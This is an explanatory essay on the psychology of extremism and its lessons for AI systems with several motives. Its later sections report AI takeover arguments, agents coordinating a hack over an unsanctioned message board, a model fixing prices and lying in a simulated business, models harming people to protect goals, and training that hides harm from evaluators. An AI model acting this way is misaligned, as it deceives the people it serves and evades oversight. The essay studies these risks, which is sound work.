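The Canadian psychologist Robert Vallerand distinguishes two ways of loving an activity or a cause. People with a harmonious passion fit it in with the rest of their lives, while those with an obsessive passion feel an urge they can't control, stake their self-worth on the cause and neglect other things for it. Because both groups may be equally committed, the distinction helps test whether imbalance matters more than strength of feeling. If it does, only obsessive passion should lead to violence.

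In 2012 Blanka Rip, Vallerand and a colleague found that among supporters of independence for Quebec, harmonious passion went with peaceful activism and obsessive passion with violent activism. Bélanger, Adam-Troian and colleagues (2021), in *Ideological Passion and Radical Activism*, then tested whether humiliation makes obsessive passion more dangerous. In three online studies, they asked Americans how far they agreed with acts such as physically attacking political opponents.

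The figures in the table show how many standard deviations support for radical acts rises for each standard deviation of obsessive passion.

| Participants | What varied | Link between obsessive passion and support for radical acts |
|---|---|---|
| 238 Republicans | How often they reported feeling humiliated | 0.32 with little humiliation, 0.95 with a lot |
| 612 supporters of Black Lives Matter | Whether they first wrote about being ridiculed | 0.23 with no writing, 0.57 after writing |
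| 416 environmentalists | Whether they first wrote about being admired or about television | Weaker after writing about admiration, but possibly by chance (p = 0.08) |

Harmonious passion did not predict support for radical acts in any of the studies. Writing about a time when other people ridiculed the whole movement did not strengthen the effect of obsessive passion, so members' own humiliation seems to have mattered more than their group's.

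In the third study, Bélanger and colleagues also measured goal shielding, the suppression of other goals, by asking people whether they could think of anything else when they thought about the environment. More obsessive people reported more shielding, and people who reported more shielding were more supportive of radical acts. Remembering a time when others had admired them weakened the link between people's obsession and shielding from 0.72 to 0.49. Bélanger and colleagues believe this was the first evidence that goal shielding is associated with radicalism in political activism.

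The evidence for goal shielding has two weaknesses. Shielding predicted peaceful activism as strongly as radical activism, with a coefficient of 0.20 for both. Someone who can think only about the environment may simply be willing to do more for it, whether by raising money or breaking the law. The questions about shielding also resemble those about obsessive passion, such as whether people sometimes lose control over their involvement, so a strong link between the two isn't surprising.

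Very few participants had violent views. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for radical acts averaged 1.55 among the Republicans and 1.56 among the environmentalists, so many of the differences were probably between strong disagreement and slightly weaker disagreement. The low-humiliation figure for Republicans is also hard to interpret, because it is for someone one standard deviation below the average, and that score would be 0.77, below the scale's minimum of 1.

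### What the surveys can show

*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) combined 248 results from 75 samples, with 30,082 participants. It covered needs for relationships, self-esteem, respect and self-fulfilment, including the desire for meaning or certainty. The average correlation between needs and extremism was practically zero (0.02), but this average combined two opposite results. People who said their needs were satisfied were slightly less extreme (−0.09), and people with a stronger desire to satisfy a need were more extreme (0.21).

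If desire and extremism are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.21 means that about 57 in 100 people with above-average desire are also above average in extremism, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. We can therefore learn something about groups from their needs, but very little about which person will become an extremist.

The results also say much more about opinions than about acts, as this breakdown shows.

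| What the researchers measured | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Intention or willingness to act | 118 |
| Attitudes or beliefs | 80 |
| Support for a group or desire to join it | 30 |
| Support for other people's actions | 18 |
| Behaviour | 2 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the results concerned behaviour, such as the number of people an attacker had killed, and only 30 of the 248 results came from extremist samples. Wood and Hales also found that needs correlated positively with Islamist extremism (0.19) but negatively with far-left extremism (−0.21), which is hard to reconcile with a theory that explains both in the same way.

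A separate meta-analysis of the 3N model looks more favourable. In *Significance Quest*, Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues (2024) combined 42 studies and found a strong association between the quest for significance and violent extremism. The association was moderate for narratives and networks, and low for the need for significance. The results depended on how researchers had measured or manipulated these variables.

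Measuring how much someone wants respect doesn't show whether he has a competing motive. A man who badly wants respect may want a quiet family life just as much, and so counts as balanced by Kruglanski's standard. Researchers who measure only the first desire can't tell him apart from someone who has stopped caring about his family. To test whether competing motives restrain people, they would need to measure both motives in the same person and then see what he did.

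A 2025 survey, *From relatedness frustrated to violent extremism*, comes a little closer. In it, Waterschoot and Roets found that people who felt cut off from others were more aggressive and more favourable to violent extremism. But aggressive people were less likely to hold such views if they also tended to feel concern for people in trouble. This is what we would expect if concern for others restrains aggression, but the survey measured attitudes, so it can't show that concern stopped anyone from attacking.

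### Leaving for family or work

If extremists suppress their other motives instead of losing them, those motives should sometimes come back. People who leave violent groups often describe something like this. Kruglanski and colleagues cite case studies in which activists in or near their thirties begin to find front-line work forced and uncomfortable. They miss having a career, a family and a secure home, and some feel guilty about what they have done. In one rehabilitation programme, participants were more likely to give up terrorism if it offered them a job.

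In a 2001 article in *The Atlantic*, the American terrorism researcher Bruce Hoffman retold a Palestinian general's story about Black September, the group behind the attack on Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics. When Palestinian leaders wanted to disband the group, they introduced its members to young women and offered money, a flat and a peaceful job to those who married. Couples who had a baby within a year got more. The general said the men later turned down even legitimate trips abroad because they were afraid of being arrested and losing what they had.

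If the general's account is accurate, these men gave up violence without anyone changing their political beliefs. It is less clear that inner conflict restrained them, because they also feared arrest. They may have feared it more once they had families, so their new attachments and the threat of punishment probably restrained them in combination. The men's leaders had also decided that the campaign should end, which removed much of their reason to continue.

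Family and work may be less common reasons for leaving than such stories suggest. In 2017 Mary Beth Altier and colleagues analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. The writers more often said they left because they were fed up with the group than because they were drawn to life outside it. They were disillusioned with its strategy or actions, had quarrelled with leaders or members, disliked their daily tasks or were burnt out.

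Kruglanski's theory allows for both kinds of exit, since balance can return when the dominant need weakens or when another need gets stronger. Only the second is good evidence that competing motives restrain people. Kruglanski and colleagues mention foreign fighters who joined the war in Syria and Iraq and ended up cleaning toilets for commanders who despised them. Someone who leaves for that reason may want glory as much as ever and simply have realised that he won't get it there.

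People who leave also have reasons to tell a flattering story, and there are usually no similar accounts from those who died or stayed. A better study would follow members over time to see whether those who had children left sooner than similar members who did not. It would also have to establish which came first, because some people may start a family only after deciding to leave.

The methods groups use to keep people are more revealing. Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari described how Palestinian organisations filmed suicide-attack volunteers reading a farewell message. A volunteer who then changed his mind would have to face the people who had already honoured him as a martyr. An organisation would have little reason to make backing out so humiliating if its volunteers had no remaining wish to live. This doesn't show how strong that wish was, but it suggests that the organisers expected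 it to come back.

### Is the theory true by definition?

Kruglanski and colleagues first define extremism as a deliberate departure from how most people in a society would behave. Later in the same article, they write that extremism is "defined by the extent of motivational imbalance". In *Living on the Edge*, Moskalenko and Kruglanski (2025) also describe extremism as a psychological state of motivational imbalance. If extremism means motivational imbalance, then saying that imbalance causes extremism only restates the definition.

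Part of the argument about rarity has the same problem. Kruglanski says that most people "by definition" want to satisfy all their basic needs, so only a minority can bear a long period of imbalance. That follows from calling the needs basic, and is not evidence of whether people find it hard to neglect their friends for ten years.

The theory can be tested if "extreme" describes the act and "imbalance" describes the person's motives, as defined here, but some cases are then hard for it to explain. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 and the SS doctors at Auschwitz committed some of the worst acts in history without obviously giving up their other needs, because the killing hardly threatened those needs. A man can also devote himself to chess so completely that he loses his job and his marriage, without ever hurting anyone else.

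Kruglanski has a partial answer to the first kind of case. He compares motivational balance with health. Most people are usually healthy, but a plague can make a whole population ill, and a war can put most people out of balance. Imbalance is therefore usually rare, but rarity is not part of its definition. He would still have to show which need dominated the policemen and which others it suppressed.

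Another reply is to measure imbalance separately from extreme behaviour. In *Extremism and the Extreme Personality*, Szumowska, Kruglanski and Kopetz (2023) propose that some people are more prone than others to let one motive take over, and cite evidence that this trait predicts extremism in people's motives, thoughts, feelings, behaviour and social lives. Only the evidence about behaviour bears on this objection, because the argument is circular if a questionnaire about single-mindedness predicts only single-minded motives. We would learn something new if the questionnaire predicted who later commits violence.

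The experiments on goal shielding also show that the theory can be tested, because the researchers changed the strength of one goal and then looked at what people would consider doing. But the theory's best experimental tests concern lunch choices, and its evidence about violence comes mostly from questionnaires.

### When conflict makes people more extreme

Kruglanski's theory implies that people with several strong motives should be more moderate. Kruglanski and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that supports this for political opinions. People with moderate ideologies tended to see several values as about equally important, while one value dominated for people with extreme ideologies.

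The Canadian psychologist Ian McGregor found that inner conflict can also strengthen people's convictions. In experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2001, students who thought about a difficult, unresolved dilemma in their own lives then expressed more conviction about unrelated social issues than students in a comparison group. McGregor called this compensatory conviction. In his view, people who feel uncertain about one part of their lives can escape the feeling by becoming surer about something else.

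He and his colleagues later reported similar effects on religion in three experiments published in 2010. They made some participants anxious and uncertain, then asked all of them about their religious convictions, including whether they would support a war to defend their faith. The anxious participants gave more zealous answers. Like Bélanger's studies, these experiments measured only what people said, not what they did.

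In 2011 Kyle Nash, McGregor and Mike Prentice looked more directly at conflict between goals. In four experiments with 444 people, they first brought either achievement or relationships to mind and then threatened one of them. A threat made people more convinced of their ideological opinions only if it concerned the goal already brought to mind. An obstacle to something they wanted seems to have mattered more than unpleasantness in general. The effect disappeared when people could blame their anxiety on something trivial.

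If McGregor is right, inner conflict could push a person towards extremism. A man who can't decide whether to leave his wife might find relief in a political movement that offers certainty. The movement could give him a single goal and help him suppress the doubts that led him to join. He would then look like one of Kruglanski's imbalanced extremists, even though inner conflict had led him to extremism.

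McGregor's findings need better replication. His team repeated the basic result with several kinds of threat and several measures of conviction, but mostly in small experiments at a time when few psychologists registered their plans in advance. The 2011 experiments had an average of 111 people each, divided among several conditions. With 30 people per group, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for social psychology. The effect also appeared mainly in certain people, such as those with high self-esteem in one set of experiments and those prone to anxiety in another. A real effect can vary like this, but researchers who can examine many subgroups may also find such patterns by chance.

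McGregor's main experiments don't seem to have had a large, preregistered replication, as ego depletion has. Two attempts to replicate related work have failed. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues published a project involving 21 laboratories, which did not find that thinking about death makes people defend their country more strongly. In 2018 Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues reported that reminding Americans and Dutch people of their lack of control did not increase their belief in God. These projects didn't test personal dilemmas, so they are only indirect evidence against McGregor's findings.

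Bélanger's second study is a more recent comparison, with about 200 people in each group. Remembering ridicule strengthened support for radical acts mainly among people with more obsessive passion, and had no clear effect among those with an average level. Bélanger and colleagues see their results as consistent with theories in which anxiety drives people to extreme beliefs. If they are right, conflict and humiliation may be most dangerous for people whose self-worth already depends on one cause, as the self-worth of Ainslie's compulsive rule-keepers depends on one rule.

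Kruglanski's theory also allows for conflict sometimes coming before extremism. In his theory, anything that makes a person feel insignificant, which may include an unresolved dilemma or a failed goal, can arouse the need that later dominates. He and his colleagues also say that people with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong dislike of uncertainty, tend to seize on an idea and stick to it. They think such people are more open to extremist ideologies because these divide the world simply into good and bad.

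The subject of a person's conflict may therefore matter more than its intensity. McGregor's students were torn over one thing and became more certain about another, but none of them had to choose whether to hurt someone. A man who wants to plant a bomb but keeps thinking about the people it would kill has a motive against planting it. Trouble in his marriage would give him no such motive, and might also make the bomb-makers' certainty more attractive.

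## What does the human record imply for AI systems with several motives?

Some writers have cited the divided human mind as a reason to think advanced AI will be less dangerous than many researchers fear. One fear is that a single AI will take control of the world and keep it, an outcome the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton. If every complex mind has conflicting motives, perhaps no AI could be unified enough to do this. Here, a motive in an AI system means a lasting tendency, produced by training, to favour some outcomes over others, whether or not the system feels anything.

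### Can a powerful AI stay united?

Wolf Tivy made the argument boldly in a 2023 essay for Palladium magazine. He thinks minds and states are only ever loosely unified, and mostly while they pursue a narrow goal against outside resistance. He argues that an AI that ruled the world would have no outside enemy left, so its specialised parts would compete with one another even if they agreed about ultimate values. He compares these parts to military branches, intelligence agencies and powerful cities. Any war between them, he argues, would destroy values that didn't help a part to survive.

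Tivy adds that values change the world until they no longer fit it. He thinks Americans had a clearer idea of liberty in the eighteenth century than they have now, partly because liberty succeeded. He also cites mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent about twenty years looking for designs that would provably keep their values and cooperate with copies of themselves. Tivy takes its failure to find one as a sign that no such design may exist.

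The theorems support his argument less than he suggests, because a system that can't prove it will keep its values may still keep them. Similarly, two people can cooperate for decades without proof that neither will cheat.

Tivy's argument is also about lasting control, and a divided system could do terrible harm long before it fell apart. The Nazi state lasted only twelve years, long enough for the killings at Józefów and Auschwitz. Tivy also says that minds are most unified when they act against outside resistance, as an AI would if it seized power from humanity. He doesn't claim that the alternative to a singleton is safe, either. He expects new forms of artificial life to struggle with one another in a future that may be incompatible with natural human beings.

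Kaj Sotala answered an argument of this kind in December 2023. He agreed that inner conflict is a problem for complex minds, but pointed out that people and organisations still act largely as if they had unified goals. People also differ in how unified they are. Sotala thinks trauma makes people less unified, while therapy and some kinds of meditation make them more unified. He thinks a designer could build similar mechanisms into an AI.

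He also suspects that some human inconsistency has social causes. Someone whose neighbours would punish him for a trait has a reason to hide it in public, but still wants to express it when he can get away with it. An AI trained towards a single goal would have no such reason, though a chatbot trained to give everyone acceptable answers might.

Sotala imagines an AI whose system for setting priorities puts a subsystem for developing nanotechnology in charge. The subsystem keeps studying minute details long after they stop being useful for taking over the world. If the other subsystems can't change the priorities, the AI is stuck. If they can, each has an incentive to seize and keep control of them. Sotala therefore thinks the first superintelligent AI is likely to fail at anything as complex as taking over the world. But he expects different developers to keep trying, and thinks AI can become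 far more unified than people can.

If each of ten independent systems has a 20 per cent chance of being unified enough to succeed, the chance that at least one is unified enough is about 89 per cent. The others might still do a great deal of damage in failed attempts.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also rejects the assumption that an AI must pursue only one narrow goal. He says models acquire a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from, and that later training selects among these. But he expects models to keep developing strange behaviour, some of it coherent and persistent, and some of it destructive. He adds that models become more coherent over long periods as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it.

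One of Amodei's examples is an AI that decides it is justified in exterminating humanity because people eat animals. Its moral motive would favour the killing, as Fiske and Rai say moral motives often do in people.

Separate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can also act together without being one mind. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days.

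### When none of the motives opposes the harm

Suppose an AI manages a factory and has separate motives to raise output, cut costs and save time. Dumping toxic waste in a river scores 2 for output, 6 for cost and 3 for time, a total of 11. Safe disposal scores 1, 2 and 2, a total of 5. The AI dumps the waste whether it adds up the scores, follows its strongest motive or alternates between motives. Giving every motive a veto makes no difference, because dumping scores higher on all three. But if the AI is also concerned for people downstream, and dumping scores −8 on that concern, the total for dumping falls to 3, below the 5 for safe disposal.

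An AI system with more motives might be more likely to have concern for people among them. If each of 20 motives had an independent 10 per cent chance of being concern for people, 88 per cent of systems would have at least one such motive. But motives that come from the same training are unlikely to be independent, and one motive among 20 may be too weak to change the outcome, or may get people only a small share of whatever the system controls.

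Muraven tries to avoid this problem by starting from human goals. He thinks a badly specified goal would do less damage if it were one of many. But the list of human motives he uses includes dominance, gaining control and increasing one's resources as well as helping others, so an AI system that copied the list faithfully would have all of these motives.

Muraven also allows for some goals to be sacrosanct, overriding all the rest. Those few goals would then keep people safe, and conflict among the others would hardly matter. He recognises that such a goal could make a system less useful. A system trained too strongly never to hurt a human might be unable to give an injection.

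A motive against particular means, such as lying or hacking, is also limited because it protects people only if every way of causing the harm requires those means. A very capable system may find a way that doesn't. Cushman and colleagues suspected a similar limit in people, who may feel an aversion to committing violence but not to signing an order for it.

### Do trained systems have a motive against harm?

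Current AI assistants seem to have something like harm aversion. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users meet. If they are right, the Assistant could get some of its reluctance to harm people from the human beings and fictional characters in that text.

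Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe an indirect test of what a model prefers. In it, a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will solve a simple probability problem, and if it lands tails, it will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The user's message stops just before announcing the result, and the model continues it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it gave a substantially higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each result about 50 per cent.

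The later training therefore created a preference that affected even the user's side of the conversation. But guessing that a coin will land heads is very different from refusing a harmful act that would complete a task.

The preference may also be easier to remove than a person's. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests went on to express desires to harm people or take over the world. The training did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. They attribute the difference to what the code implies about the character who wrote it. Someone who secretly makes a customer's program unsafe is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person.

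Harm aversion also varies from person to person, but all copies of an AI model have the same training. If that training leaves out a motive against some kind of harm, every copy will lack it.

### How models settle conflicts between values

Researchers can look for an arbitration rule inside a model more directly than they can in a person. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) places values such as honesty and helpfulness in a shared representation of a model's internal activity and uses the difference between two values' positions to infer which has priority. The method also worked on pairs of values it had not learned from directly, with average accuracy ranging from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was less accurate when both values were protective.

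In one small model, Che and Wu also altered the internal activity and shifted the trade-off in the intended direction for all eight pairs they tried. This looks more like weighing than a veto, although their method assumes weighing from the start because it subtracts one value from another. The result also means that someone with access to a model's internals might be able to weaken a protective value.

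A model's answers about its values may not predict its choices when those values conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a general questionnaire about values with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, abstract values concerned with society as a whole tended to lose priority to practical values tied to personal life and relationships. People's answers about imagined choices can also fail to predict what they do, as FeldmanHall's experiment with money and shocks showed.

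*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examines a conflict closer to those in the human evidence, between a model's assigned goal and the harm needed to protect that goal. It compares how models respond to the same conflict in formats ranging from a one-token answer to several rounds of tool use. According to its review of earlier work, models have structured priorities, but these depend on how researchers elicit them. A refusal in a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a veto would operate when the same model is running a company's computers.

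Motives in a model might also be active one at a time. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility of a "router", a simple mechanism that selects which persona responds. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever persona kept them talking, even if no persona had that aim. A kind persona would then not restrain a manipulative one, just as Joan's ideals in Minsky's example have no effect while her Business Self is active. Marks and colleagues also consider other possibilities, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour personas explain.

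### Does more time help?

A delay can save a suicidal person because the wish to die often weakens within hours. But if an operator pauses a language model for an hour and then restarts it with the same text and settings, nothing inside it has changed. Delaying the model's action can help only by allowing more reasoning, bringing in new information or giving a person time to step in.

The best evidence on longer reasoning comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who generally gave models each task at least 30 times. They divided the models' errors into two components:

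error = bias² + variance

Bias is being wrong in the same way each time, and variance is giving different results on different attempts. They defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. When the researchers deliberately allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in most of the models. In one example about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt. Extra time improved some answers, but it didn't reliably lead a model back to one settled view.

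In one family of models, larger versions were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. These results can still be consistent with Amodei's claim that coherence rises with capability, because incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 20, of which 10 comes from variance, and a large one has an error of 5, of which 4 comes from variance. The large model is more incoherent by this measure, at 80 per cent against 50, yet it is more consistent and more accurate. The models date from 2025, so newer ones trained for longer tasks may also behave differently.

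Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they worry that consistent errors could dominate when training rewards the wrong thing.

An AI system can behave incoherently without having conflicting motives, just as an archer's arrows can scatter around the target when the archer has no motive to miss. Incoherent behaviour can also be dangerous when a system runs many times, since even a very rare irreversible act becomes likely over enough runs. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers made a model more consistent, but they point out that this usually can't be done with actions, because the world can't be reset between attempts.

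### What training rewards

Training can encourage inner disagreement when the disagreement helps a model reach the right answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used 8,262 problems to compare two models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that lacked this training. After allowing for the length of the reasoning, shifts of perspective were 21 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in its counterpart, and 38 points more common in QwQ-32B. In a chemistry problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1 proposed an explanation and then objected to it.

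Kim and colleagues also strengthened an internal feature of a smaller model that is associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles rose from 27 to 55 per cent, and its output included more questioning of its own approach. In another experiment, they rewarded small models only for correct answers in the required format, yet self-questioning and shifts in perspective became more frequent in the models' output.

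These perspectives disagree about how to solve a problem rather than whether to solve it. Kim and colleagues had another AI model rate the personality of each perspective. In the reasoning models, the perspectives varied more in agreeableness and emotional stability but less in conscientiousness, which the researchers interpret to mean that the perspectives were more consistently engaged and dutiful. Personality ratings of a passage of reasoning are imprecise, but a debate among dutiful perspectives might improve a plan for a cyberattack just as it improves an answer to a chemistry question.

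An objection that stops the task is less likely to survive training that rewards only finished work. Suppose a system earns 10 points for finishing a task and nothing for stopping, and loses 50 if an evaluator notices that it caused harm. If evaluators notice one harmful act in ten, finishing harmfully earns 5 points on average, so training favours it. Stopping scores better only if they notice more than one in five. Even then, the system may learn to avoid harm only where an evaluator could see it, which would be closer to fear of punishment than to conscience.

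Developers can also reward refusals, and the coin-flip test suggests this training has an effect. But a model can still put an assigned goal first. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.

An AI agent therefore resembles Milgram's participants more than it resembles a man with a grudge. It has no reason of its own to want the harm, but someone has given it a task, and its training has rewarded it for finishing tasks. Many of Milgram's participants carried on even though they were visibly troubled.

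Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, two of whom also worked on the study of reasoning models, see conflict as a resource and want to build it into institutions as well (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, 2026). A government AI system might, for instance, check a company's hiring algorithm for bias. This would restrain the company's system from outside, as the fellow teachers who refused to go on restrained participants in Milgram's experiment, and it could work even if the company's system had no motive against discrimination. But the government's system has to be able to object, and if both systems came from the same training, it might overlook the same harms.
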